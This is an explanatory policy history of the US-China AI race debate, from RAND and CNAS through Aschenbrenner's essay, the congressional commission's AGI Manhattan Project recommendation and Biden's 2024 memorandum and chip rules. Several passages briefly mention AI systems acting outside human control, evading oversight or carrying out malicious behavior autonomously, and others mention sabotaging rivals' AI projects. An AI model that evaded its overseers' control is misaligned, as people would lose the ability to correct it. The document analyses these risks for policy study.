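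RAND's ideas also reached AI companies. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei described an "entente strategy", which Transformer notes he credited to a RAND draft. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and deny its rivals the necessary chips, gaining a military advantage and economic benefits it could share. Authoritarian countries could then accept liberal democracy in return for some of those benefits or face a far stronger opponent. The year before, Amodei had wanted a lead over other countries to give the United States time for safety rules, but in this essay the lead also decides who shapes the world afterwards.

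CNAS, whose 2018 report had compared AI to electricity, was closer to the Democratic foreign policy establishment. Kurt Campbell, one of its founders, became Biden's coordinator for Asia policy in January 2021, and Colin Kahl, a former senior fellow there, ran policy at the Pentagon from 2021 to 2023. CNAS's funders include governments, defense contractors and technology companies, and Matsakis identified Open Philanthropy as another. A person familiar with the matter told Matsakis that CNAS had been coordinating with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a newer group that worked on risks from frontier AI and drew on Open Philanthropy money.

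CNAS has since written about AGI at length without accepting that the first country to build it wins. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already here, and asks how a country would turn it into power. It concludes that the country would have to use AGI for specific valuable tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this might not work. But CNAS also recommended that the government rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China got there first. Both make sense as insurance. A think tank's doubts about decisive advantage may change its advice very little, since a small chance of being dominated is enough to justify quite aggressive preparations.

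### The Horizon fellowships and the charge of undue influence

While working at CSET, Remco Zwetsloot kept meeting engineers and scientists who knew the technology but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. His solution was a fellowship program, now the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training and then look for a placement in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. If both sides agree, Horizon pays the fellow for a year or two. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot said that most fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior ones $70,000. Open Philanthropy incubated the program and provided almost $3 million for the first class, in 2022. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organizations, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington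 Examiner.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), an article in *Fortune*, summarizes Politico's October 2023 investigation of the program. More than a dozen fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were working on AI policy in Congress, federal agencies and influential think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings on AI in May and July 2023. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that this network was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks instead of rules that would constrain technology companies now. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for such placements, so the arrangement was legal, but many of Politico's sources called it a conflict of interest.

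Zwetsloot responded in the Chronicle interview a month later, saying that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off", that Horizon took no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Horizon's policy was to turn down money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He also said that some fellows from AI companies were quite critical of their former employers. Someone close to Horizon later told the Washington Examiner that the fellows disagreed among themselves about export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

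Nobody disputes who paid, but it is unclear whether the fellows changed anything. A foundation can have influence without instructing anyone, by funding a program likely to attract people who share its concerns. But the elected officials picked their fellows, and Blumenthal, at least, was already proposing to regulate AI companies through licensing, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a distraction from regulation.

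By late 2025 the charge had changed, and the Examiner complained that fellows had worked on policies that effective altruists favored, especially controls on chip exports to China. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researching them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority in buying the best chips. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. In Congress, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. Neither Politico, as Lazzaro summarized its investigation, nor the Examiner accused the fellows of promoting a race to AGI.

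### A State Department report on catastrophe

The State Department commissioned a study of catastrophic risks from AI before ChatGPT came out. It hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gave government employees technical briefings on AI, under a $250,000 contract that TIME found in public records. Gladstone delivered the report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), in February 2024. The Harris brothers had founded the company, and Mark Beall had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon. The three had spoken to more than 200 people, including national security officials, experts on weapons of mass destruction, and executives and researchers at AI companies, as Egan reported for CNN in *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*.

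Harris and colleagues warned that people could use advanced AI as a weapon and that developers could lose control of it. The race they described was between companies. They blamed much of the risk on "an acute competitive dynamic among the frontier AI labs," as quoted in Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024).

Harris and colleagues' main proposals were much stricter than anything in Executive Order 14110. According to TIME, they wanted Congress to make it illegal to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power, and a new federal agency to set the limit. Developers just below the limit would need the government's permission to train and release new models. They also said the government should urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, tighten controls on making and exporting AI chips, and fund research on making advanced AI safe.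 They wanted international agreements and, eventually, an international regulator. The chip controls matter a good deal to this plan because, without them, Chinese developers might overtake American ones limited by the cap. Amodei had made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023, but he had asked for mandatory testing rather than a cap.

The study got a lot of press but had little visible effect on policy. The State Department had paid for it, though a disclaimer on the title page said the views were not the government's. Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on training. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said in an interview that he saw "a lot of hype" in the study but also "a lot of real-world threats". Krietzberg (2024) published the interview as *Expert on government-commissioned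 AI threat report*, with a headline that still called the study a good plan. The Gladstone study shows that some officials were willing to pay for advice about losing control of AI, but not that they followed it.

### What winning would mean

By 2025 RAND was studying AGI as a separate subject. That February, Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd published a paper on five problems that AGI could create for national security: a sudden "wonder weapon", slower shifts in the balance of power, non-experts able to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems acting outside human control, and instability between countries. RAND did not predict when AGI would arrive. The Berkman Klein Center, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, its announcement of a talk by RAND researchers, wrote that AGI was "plausible" and that officials should take it seriously, but that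 its pace was deeply uncertain.

Governments can't work on these problems one at a time. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarizes a June talk in which Mitre stressed that progress on one may make another worse. For example, a country that hurries to get the wonder weapon first gives its rivals a reason to hurry too, and all of them have less time to make sure they can control what they build.

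RAND took this work directly to people in government. On March 25 Mitre testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, and opened by asking what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). RAND also ran a series of "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers and recommended a response to a development in AI. Such exercises may influence people more than a report does, because participants have to reason for a few hours as if AGI had arrived, whether or not they believe it will. That September the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, brought people to the Capitol to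 discuss AGI and national security, according to the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026).

But the think tanks did not agree on what the United States should be trying to win. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, thought that Washington was paying too much attention to AGI. They counted five races with China:

- **Innovation**, which includes the race to AGI. American companies were ahead, but the best Chinese models were only months behind.
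- **National security.** The winner would be whoever got AI into its armed forces and intelligence agencies soonest, and Chinese companies had to cooperate with the military.
- **The economy.** China led the world in installing industrial robots, and the United States risked mass unemployment if it automated quickly.
- **Global infrastructure.** Chinese companies were selling cheap, adequate systems to developing countries that American investors neglected.
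- **The race to the bottom on safety**, which both countries should want to avoid.

Kahl and Mitre wrote that reaching AGI first "may not prove decisive", because powerful models would spread, and that victory would depend on who used them best. They kept the word "race" and much of the policy that went with it, including strict export controls, more energy for data centers and better security at AI companies. But they wanted narrow cooperation with China, starting with exchanging information about AI accidents, since either country could lose control of a system or let terrorists get hold of one.

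Schmidt took AGI more seriously as a finish line. In *Genesis*, published in November 2024, Schmidt, Kissinger and Craig Mundie predicted that countries would rush to be first and that "a security dilemma of existential nature awaits". The political scientist Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, objected that the book contradicts itself. In it, AI brings both order and chaos, and leaders can't trust their intelligence even though machines kill with near certainty. Almost any conclusion follows from premises like these. He also pointed out that defense contractors profit from the prospect of a Chinese victory. Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, an extreme forecast even in 2025, but his objection to the book's logic doesn't depend on it.

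In March 2025 Schmidt proposed a way out of that dilemma in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement six weeks earlier telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Even so, the three argued against a government crash program to build superintelligence. They expected it to fail, for these reasons:

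1. A country that built superintelligence first might be able to disarm all the others. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals could not accept either outcome.
2. The rivals would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded.
3. They would probably be able to. Spies could watch it and hackers could quietly spoil its training runs. As a last resort, a rival could attack the data centers or their power plants, which are large and hard to hide.
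4. Knowing this, no government would expect a bid for dominance to work, so none should try.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already existed. They suggested making it safer by agreeing on how sabotage might escalate and by building data centers far from cities. They also recommended keeping AI chips and model weights away from terrorists, and making more chips in the United States. They accepted that superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage and that people could lose control of it, and they saw both as reasons not to race for it. Yet two months earlier SCSP, which Schmidt chaired, had urged Trump's team to start several programs modeled on the Manhattan Project.

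Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction a country retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss, but under the new doctrine it would have to strike first, at a project that was becoming dangerous but wasn't finished. A natural trigger would be AI systems taking over AI research, but this would be hard to detect because companies hand over that research one task at a time, in the same data centers that run their ordinary products. A government might start a war with a nuclear power over an ordinary AI product if it acted too early, or be too late if it waited for certainty. Sabotage might also only delay a project, and its owners could respond by hiding or spreading out their computers. If governments doubt that their rivals would attack, they have no reason to stop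 racing.

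## 2024: the call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have to take charge of building superintelligence, and argued that the United States had to build it before China did. By November a commission that advises Congress had recommended a national program to acquire AGI, and by January the incoming Trump administration had a memo proposing several such programs.

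### The argument of *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. After OpenAI fired him, he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, and founded an AGI investment fund, as The New Atlantis recounts in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Transformer reports that the fund holds more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centers. He therefore profits if people act on his forecast, although he may have invested because he believed it.

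In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he extrapolated from the growth of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with better algorithms that get the same result from less of it. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing roughly threefold a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold. He compared GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and those of GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student's. He expected effective compute to grow another 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, bringing a second jump in ability of the same size. The trend alone would give only 10,000-fold growth. The rest depended on the higher of his estimates for computing power, which required training clusters costing $100 billion or more. He also expected developers to keep "unhobbling" models, for example by giving them tools, until chatbots became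 agents that could work like remote employees. He concluded that models could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Developers were running out of internet text to train on, which he admitted could stall progress, but he thought they would find a way around it.

If models can do AI research, they can help build their successors. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, and soon run them at ten or even 100 times human speed. He expected progress to speed up far less, because the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. He assumed a tenfold speedup, enough to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. The best counterargument he had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who questioned whether extra researchers would make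 such a difference, since the tens of thousands of academics already in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading companies.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage of a technological lead. An American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead in technology destroyed Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground campaign. The coalition lost 292 people and the Iraqis at least 20,000. He thought superintelligence could bring about a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a country two or three years ahead would have a similar advantage. It might even be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers before they fired. If the intelligence explosion was fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice.

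He thought China's leaders probably weren't yet convinced about AGI, and he did not say the country was already in an all-out race. But he thought it could catch up once they were convinced. China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. It could make its own AI chips and steal the algorithms. The chips were perhaps two or three times worse value than Nvidia's, but he did not think that would stop China from catching up.

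The AI companies' secrets would be easy to steal, according to *Lock Down the Labs*. Thousands of employees knew the most important ones, and hardly anyone had checked their backgrounds. Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 3 would keep out North Korea and level 4 might keep out the most capable states. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He also cited a security expert who thought China could probably steal a finished AGI even if companies launched a crash program to protect it. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10%.

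Aschenbrenner's argument led to a government effort he called *The Project*, which he expected to be under way by 2027 or 2028. AI companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so the government would not have to nationalize them. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. Aschenbrenner wanted this for constitutional as well as military reasons, since he did not think an AI company's chief executive should personally command the most powerful weapon in the world. He described the project as more a prediction than a proposal, but he also called it the only sane option, so it is hard to read the essay as anything but advocacy.

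### Old premises and an unusual conclusion

Aschenbrenner accepted all five claims that this history uses to classify talk of an AI race, and he took several of them from people worried about catastrophe. He opened his chapter on the intelligence explosion with a passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, who described the idea in 1965. Bostrom later built on Good's work, and the idea of a decisive advantage comes from Bostrom. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted Aschenbrenner's roots in effective altruism.

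Most people who had worked on these ideas did not conclude that one country should race to build AGI. Bostrom wanted superintelligence developed only for the benefit of all humanity, Bengio had told the Senate that no single country should win, and the organizers of the 2023 open letter wanted a pause. In *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner credited the "doomers" with seeing AGI coming early, but called their proposals naive and said they ignored the threat from authoritarian governments. He was equally critical of the accelerationists, who he thought denied the risks only because they didn't really believe in AGI.

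But his main reason for wanting a big lead was safety. He expected that developers might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they could control what they were building, which would be possible with a lead of two years but not two months. Amodei had described the same breathing room to the Senate in 2023, though with much less at stake. Some people concerned with safety therefore already supported the argument for a lead, to which Aschenbrenner added a deadline, the prospect of war and a proposal for a government project.

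Amodei proposed his own version, an "entente" of democracies, in October 2024. Both plans end with an offer to share AI's benefits with other countries, which both men compared to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Amodei did not propose that the government merge AI companies like his. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs if it gave up its own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules, while Amodei hoped that authoritarian countries would eventually accept the offer and become democracies. That would require the Chinese Communist Party to give up power, so it would have more reason to fight Amodei's plan than Aschenbrenner's.

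### The commission's first recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its 12 members, who can advise Congress but have no power to make policy. All 12 approved the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which they delivered on November 19. It contains 32 recommendations, and the commissioners picked out ten as the most important. The first of these was to start a Manhattan Project for AGI, and the second was to end duty-free entry for packages worth less than $800.

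The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program". They wanted it "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". They proposed two powers to carry this out:

- **Long contracts.** Congress would let the executive branch sign broad contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and would provide the money. Congress usually funds the government a year at a time, which is awkward for a company deciding whether to build a data center.
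- **Priority over other buyers.** The secretary of defense would give a "DX" rating to items that AI developers need. This is the highest rating in the system that the Pentagon uses to get supplies for urgent programs. A supplier with a DX order has to fill it before lower-rated military orders and before anything for ordinary customers.

In this version, the companies would build AGI with public money and priority access to supplies. That fits the contracting arrangement Aschenbrenner had imagined, but the recommendation omits the security measures and public chain of command that were among his main reasons for a project.

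The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different standards, because a system could be as good as people in every domain without beating the best of them at anything. The second is close to superintelligence, so Congress would have been funding something well beyond what most people mean by AGI. The wording may have been hurried. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quoted the definition with "usurp" where the commission's published text now has "surpass".

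The commission's findings make a weaker case for urgency than its recommendation implies. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the chapter behind the recommendation, opens by arguing that a country with a secure lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power, especially where moving first brings an advantage. The key findings on AI mention rapid Chinese progress, large investments, military uses, and many "government-led and ostensibly private" efforts to build advanced models. But they also put the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and give each country some advantages in data. None of these findings mentions a Chinese program to reach AGI first. The chapter's history of Chinese industrial policy includes Project 596, which gave China the atomic bomb in 1964, and later state research programs. This history shows that China can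 run a crash program when its leaders want one, but it is not evidence that China was running one for AGI.

The commission held six public hearings that year and heard 59 witnesses. Commissioners Michael Wessel and Jacob Helberg chaired the hearing most relevant to AI, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, on February 1. The other five covered subjects such as consumer products, the Middle East and Chinese stockpiling. On the February hearing's commercial applications panel, Ngor Luong of the Georgetown think tank CSET testified about investment in Chinese AI, the institutions behind its commercial development, and how China governs it. The hearing also informed the commission's work on quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. Aschenbrenner's essay came out four months later, so the essay cannot have influenced the witnesses.

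Aschenbrenner may have influenced the commissioners. His essay was well known in Washington, and Ivanka Trump had shared it online in September, before the report's cutoff date of October 11. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a discussion on the effective altruists' forum, one person who had spent the day crying over the news wrote that "we contributed to this", because many important people had read Aschenbrenner. The comment shows how some people in the AI safety community felt, but it isn't evidence of what the commissioners had read. Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, gave Reuters a more traditional reason that didn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He said that countries that are first to exploit periods of rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power.

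### The memo to Trump's transition team

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), Eric Schmidt's successor to the 2021 commission, was more specific about timing. In its January 2025 memo, SCSP told the transition team to expect "the next level of AGI" that year. This was a smaller claim than it seems, because SCSP used a scale by Google DeepMind researchers on which ChatGPT already counted as "emerging" AGI. The next level, "competent", means matching at least a typical skilled adult at most intellectual tasks. SCSP said that "virtuoso" AGI, two levels above "competent", had not arrived.

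SCSP compared the two countries in three ways:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Current technology | Most of the leading models; nearly nine times as much private investment in 2023 | DeepSeek's V3 model reportedly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| National ambition | No named AGI program | Two research institutes with the open aim of reaching AGI |
| Infrastructure | Better chips; half of the world's largest data centers | About twice the electricity; over $100 billion pledged for chipmaking since the mid-2010s |

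The argument for a government program depends mostly on the middle row, which has the weakest evidence. The two research institutes exist and want to build AGI, but they don't amount to a Manhattan Project. According to Transformer, the head of one of them doubts that making language models bigger is the way to reach AGI.

Because AGI did not depend on hardware alone, SCSP thought the government could afford several "moonshot" programs at once to improve its chances. It suggested building a large AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where permits would be quick. A general would run it and the president's AI czar would oversee it, an arrangement copied from Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine program. A steering committee, modeled on the one that got radar and the atomic bomb started in 1940, would spend six months planning further programs. A national infrastructure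 bank would lend money for the largest projects. SCSP also wanted the National Security Council to draw up options for destroying, disrupting or delaying other countries' AGI systems if they became weapons against the United States.

SCSP's memo called AGI a general-purpose technology, like electricity, but said that decisive action now could "secure dominance for the next century". No country gained that kind of dominance from electricity. SCSP worried about biological weapons, cyberattacks and propaganda from rivals' AGI, but did not mention that Americans might lose control of their own AGI.

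### Would the race defeat itself?

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's 2027 forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. This objection looks weaker now. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) strongly oppose racing but think the first stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible in how much AI companies rely on AI to write their code. In the retrospective *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner more convincing on computing and energy than on what governments would do.

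Others disliked the analogy. The Manhattan Project made sense as a secret program because building the bomb involved steps that were very hard to copy. A contributor to *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an online post and discussion, pointed out that most military technologies don't involve such steps, and asked which hard step the government could keep from China. The software that lets a model plan and use tools probably doesn't qualify, since a few engineers at the contributor's own company had built a good version in a few months. Chips and huge data centers are better candidates, but the government had already imposed export controls on chips without a Manhattan Project.

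A deeper objection grants Aschenbrenner nearly everything. In *The Manhattan Trap*, published in December 2024, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman asked what follows if superintelligence really does bring a decisive military advantage and governments know it. They argued that the race then becomes too dangerous to be worth winning, for three reasons:

1. Rivals have every reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would also argue a few months later.
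2. Racing leaves less time to learn how to control the system, and a system powerful enough to defeat a great power would be a terrible thing to lose control of.
3. If the project works, whoever controls it may be too powerful for a democracy to restrain, which was also Bengio's fear.

Aschenbrenner had conceded much of this. He wrote that incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", and he worried about losing control. He also thought private executives with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, though he trusted checks and balances to restrain the government itself.

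Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this history, racing was always the better choice. Suppose that the dangers of racing cut the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2, and the reward when both race from 2 to 1. Holding back together is still worth 3, and holding back while the other races is still worth 0. Now a country does better to hold back if its rival does (3 against 2), and to race only if its rival races (1 against 0). With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks its rival will more likely than not do the same. Whether to race then depends on what each government believes about the other, and a public call for a Manhattan Project makes each less confident that the other will hold back.

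*The Free World Must Prevail*, which Aschenbrenner had published six months earlier, contains the best reply. He thought no agreement would last, because each side would gain too much by cheating. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a few secret extra ones would not have shifted the balance of power. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a small secret program could provide that lead, and neither side can be confident that the other is holding back. He preferred that the United States build a clear lead first and offer China a deal once China knew it had lost.

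This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a treaty, but Aschenbrenner's own forecasts make it less severe. He expected the largest training cluster to need 100 gigawatts of power, which nobody could hide. Secret research inside ordinary data centers would be much harder to detect, so how serious the problem is depends largely on whether the last steps to AGI need giant new clusters. Katzke and Futerman's first point also counts against his alternative, because China would have the most reason to attack when it knew it was losing.

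People who doubt that the advantage would be decisive can escape the trap. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and other analysts who expect spies to erase any lead. But if the advantage would not be decisive, the case for a crash program is also much weaker. Rendall and colleagues warn that mistaken fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

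### What became of the recommendation

In February 2025 two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still promoting the idea in an interview with Axios (*US-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). Axios found a strong appetite in both parties for beating China, and little interest from Congress or the new administration in regulating AI. Congress does not appear to have created the program. The Energy Department later compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but that program was meant to speed up science. The administration did not lock down the AI companies the way Aschenbrenner had expected. Dubach points to commercial deals and looser export controls as moves in the other direction.

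A few researchers planned for the possibility of such a project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposed seven ways to make AGI development less dangerous if the government ever took direct control of it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that a project built from existing parts could put Chinese spying or sabotage devices inside America's most sensitive data centers, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

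By March 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had turned its attention to Chinese factories. Its paper *Two Loops* (2026) repeated the 2024 definition of AGI in its glossary, but focused on how China could use low-cost open models in manufacturing to collect industrial data that nobody else had. China would need fewer advanced chips to do this. The paper concluded that even successful controls on the computing power used for training might not stop China from gaining an advantage this way.

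## The National Security Memorandum of October 2024 and Biden's last measures

President Biden signed the National Security Memorandum on AI on October 24, 2024, less than four weeks before the US-China commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The commissioners named AGI as their goal and China as the country they wanted to beat. The public text of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) does not contain the words "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence", "race" or "China".

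A classified annex covers threats from adversaries. It very probably mentions China, and it could mention AGI. People can also describe an idea without using its usual name, so the absence of these terms from the public text doesn't settle what officials believed. The phrases officials did use are better evidence of their views.

### The wording

Biden warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it moved too slowly. He said competitors were "working hard to catch up" and might soon fund research at a level American companies could not match without government help. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* interprets most of the document as a plan to outcompete China, and that seems right. But Biden's language describes a rivalry with no set end, since a country that loses ground can regain it.

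Officials described the technology as "increasingly general-purpose". Older AI tools mostly did one job each, such as recognizing faces, while a language model can write code, translate and summarize intelligence reports. The memorandum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the best performance of its day on public benchmarks. Developers have to keep improving their models to stay at the frontier, because it shifts whenever someone builds a better one, but they could in principle reach AGI and stop, since definitions of AGI compare a machine with people.

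In the passage closest to the AGI argument, officials attributed recent progress to better algorithms, more efficient chips, growing investment and larger training datasets, and wrote that these drivers "show little sign of abating". Leopold Aschenbrenner had extrapolated from similar trends to AGI by 2027. Biden's officials gave no date, conceded that nobody can predict technology with certainty, and concluded only that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". Caleb Withers, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, went further in its 2024 commentary on the text, *Noteworthy*. He thought the trends could produce models trained with at least 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by 2030, and that it would be reckless not to prepare.

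### The orders

Biden set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use it for national security, and to build international rules for it. Most of the orders under the first objective were meant to help American companies stay ahead:

- The State, Defense and Homeland Security departments had to use every legal power they had to bring AI and chip experts into the country. Biden made this a national security priority.
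- The White House chief of staff had to speed up permits for data centers and for the power plants and transmission lines that supply them. A pilot program would continue to give universities and nonprofits access to computing power.
- Within 90 days officials had to review whether spy agencies were paying enough attention to foreign threats against the AI industry, and within 180 days they had to list the weak points in its supply chain. The committee that screens foreign investments would consider whether a deal exposed training methods or model weights.
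- The AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. Companies could refuse. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department would run classified tests for hacking and nuclear risks.

The memorandum provided no money for any of this. CSIS points out that officials used the word "coordinate" for the permits because Congress, states and local governments held most of the relevant powers.

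Under the second objective, a working group had 210 days to recommend how to make buying AI easier for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Agencies had to revise their hiring, share expensive general-purpose systems, and look into building AI with allies. A companion framework limited how agencies could use AI. It banned, for example, using AI to unlawfully suppress free speech, or removing humans from decisions critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons. "High-impact" uses required testing, trained staff and continued monitoring.

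For the third objective, the State Department had 120 days to write a strategy for international rules, including guidance on dealing with competitors.

The list of dangers to test for is the part of the memorandum that most reflects the concerns of the AI safety community. The Safety Institute would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other dangerous models. The last of these is a narrow version of the feedback loop in Bostrom's argument, where AI takes over the work of improving AI.

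### How many of the five claims?

The first claim, that American leadership matters, appears throughout the memorandum. The second appears only as rivalry. Biden wanted a lead, but he also said success would depend on American leadership in creating "effective global norms", which is not how people usually judge a race. The third is missing except for the hints about increasing generality.

Officials came nearest to the fourth claim with the phrase "decisive edge", but they were writing about radar, GPS and nuclear propulsion, which gave the United States military advantages without letting it dominate every rival. The fifth claim is present but easy to miss. Officials included "unintended behavior" in their definition of AI safety and adopted the definitions in Executive Order 14110, one of which covers models that evade human control.

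Biden didn't order a crash program to build AGI, which would have been good evidence that the White House believed in a race to it. SCSP, which wanted several such programs, complained in its memo to Trump's transition team that Biden had preferred "pilot programs" to moonshots.

### Preparing for both forecasts

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University on the day Biden signed it. He openly accused China, which he called "the PRC", of using AI to repress its people and undermine the security of the United States and its allies. But he did not mention AGI or call the contest a race. He ended by promising to "win the competition for the 21st century".

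Sullivan said AI differed from earlier technologies because it was moving faster, its direction was less certain, and private companies were leading its development. He said an AI application that agencies were working on could look fundamentally different in six weeks. The experts he had consulted disagreed about what would come next. Some expected exponential growth in AI's abilities, with enormous changes "well within this decade". Others thought progress had stalled or soon would, and that the important work was applying existing systems. Sullivan did not choose between these views, and said his job was to have the government ready for "every scenario along the spectrum".

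The memorandum's measures, such as visas, power lines, protection from spies and better procurement, are worth having whether AGI arrives in 2027 or never, so officials who disagreed about AGI could agree on nearly all of them. This makes the public text poor evidence of how many officials expected AGI soon.

Sullivan's main fear was that the United States would build the best AI and then fail to use it. At a White House briefing for reporters the evening before, senior officials had also warned that slow adoption could expose the country to "strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China". This worry is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever builds AGI first gains a decisive advantage, since that advantage is supposed to come from the machine itself. Paul Scharre of CNAS argued that if the best American companies were 18 to 24 months ahead of China, but the Pentagon adopted AI five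 to ten years later than the private sector, the lead didn't "amount to much".

### The diffusion rule

In the same speech, Sullivan previewed a policy on "diffusion", the spread of AI around the world. The Commerce Department issued it on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, and described it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Earlier chip controls had applied mainly to China and a limited number of other countries. This one covered most of the world, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* divides into three tiers:

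1. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, could buy advanced chips without a license.
2. About 120 other countries had caps. Commerce would normally approve sales until a country reached its allocation, and refuse them after that. The standard allocation was equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. Small orders didn't count towards it.
3. Adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could not buy the chips.

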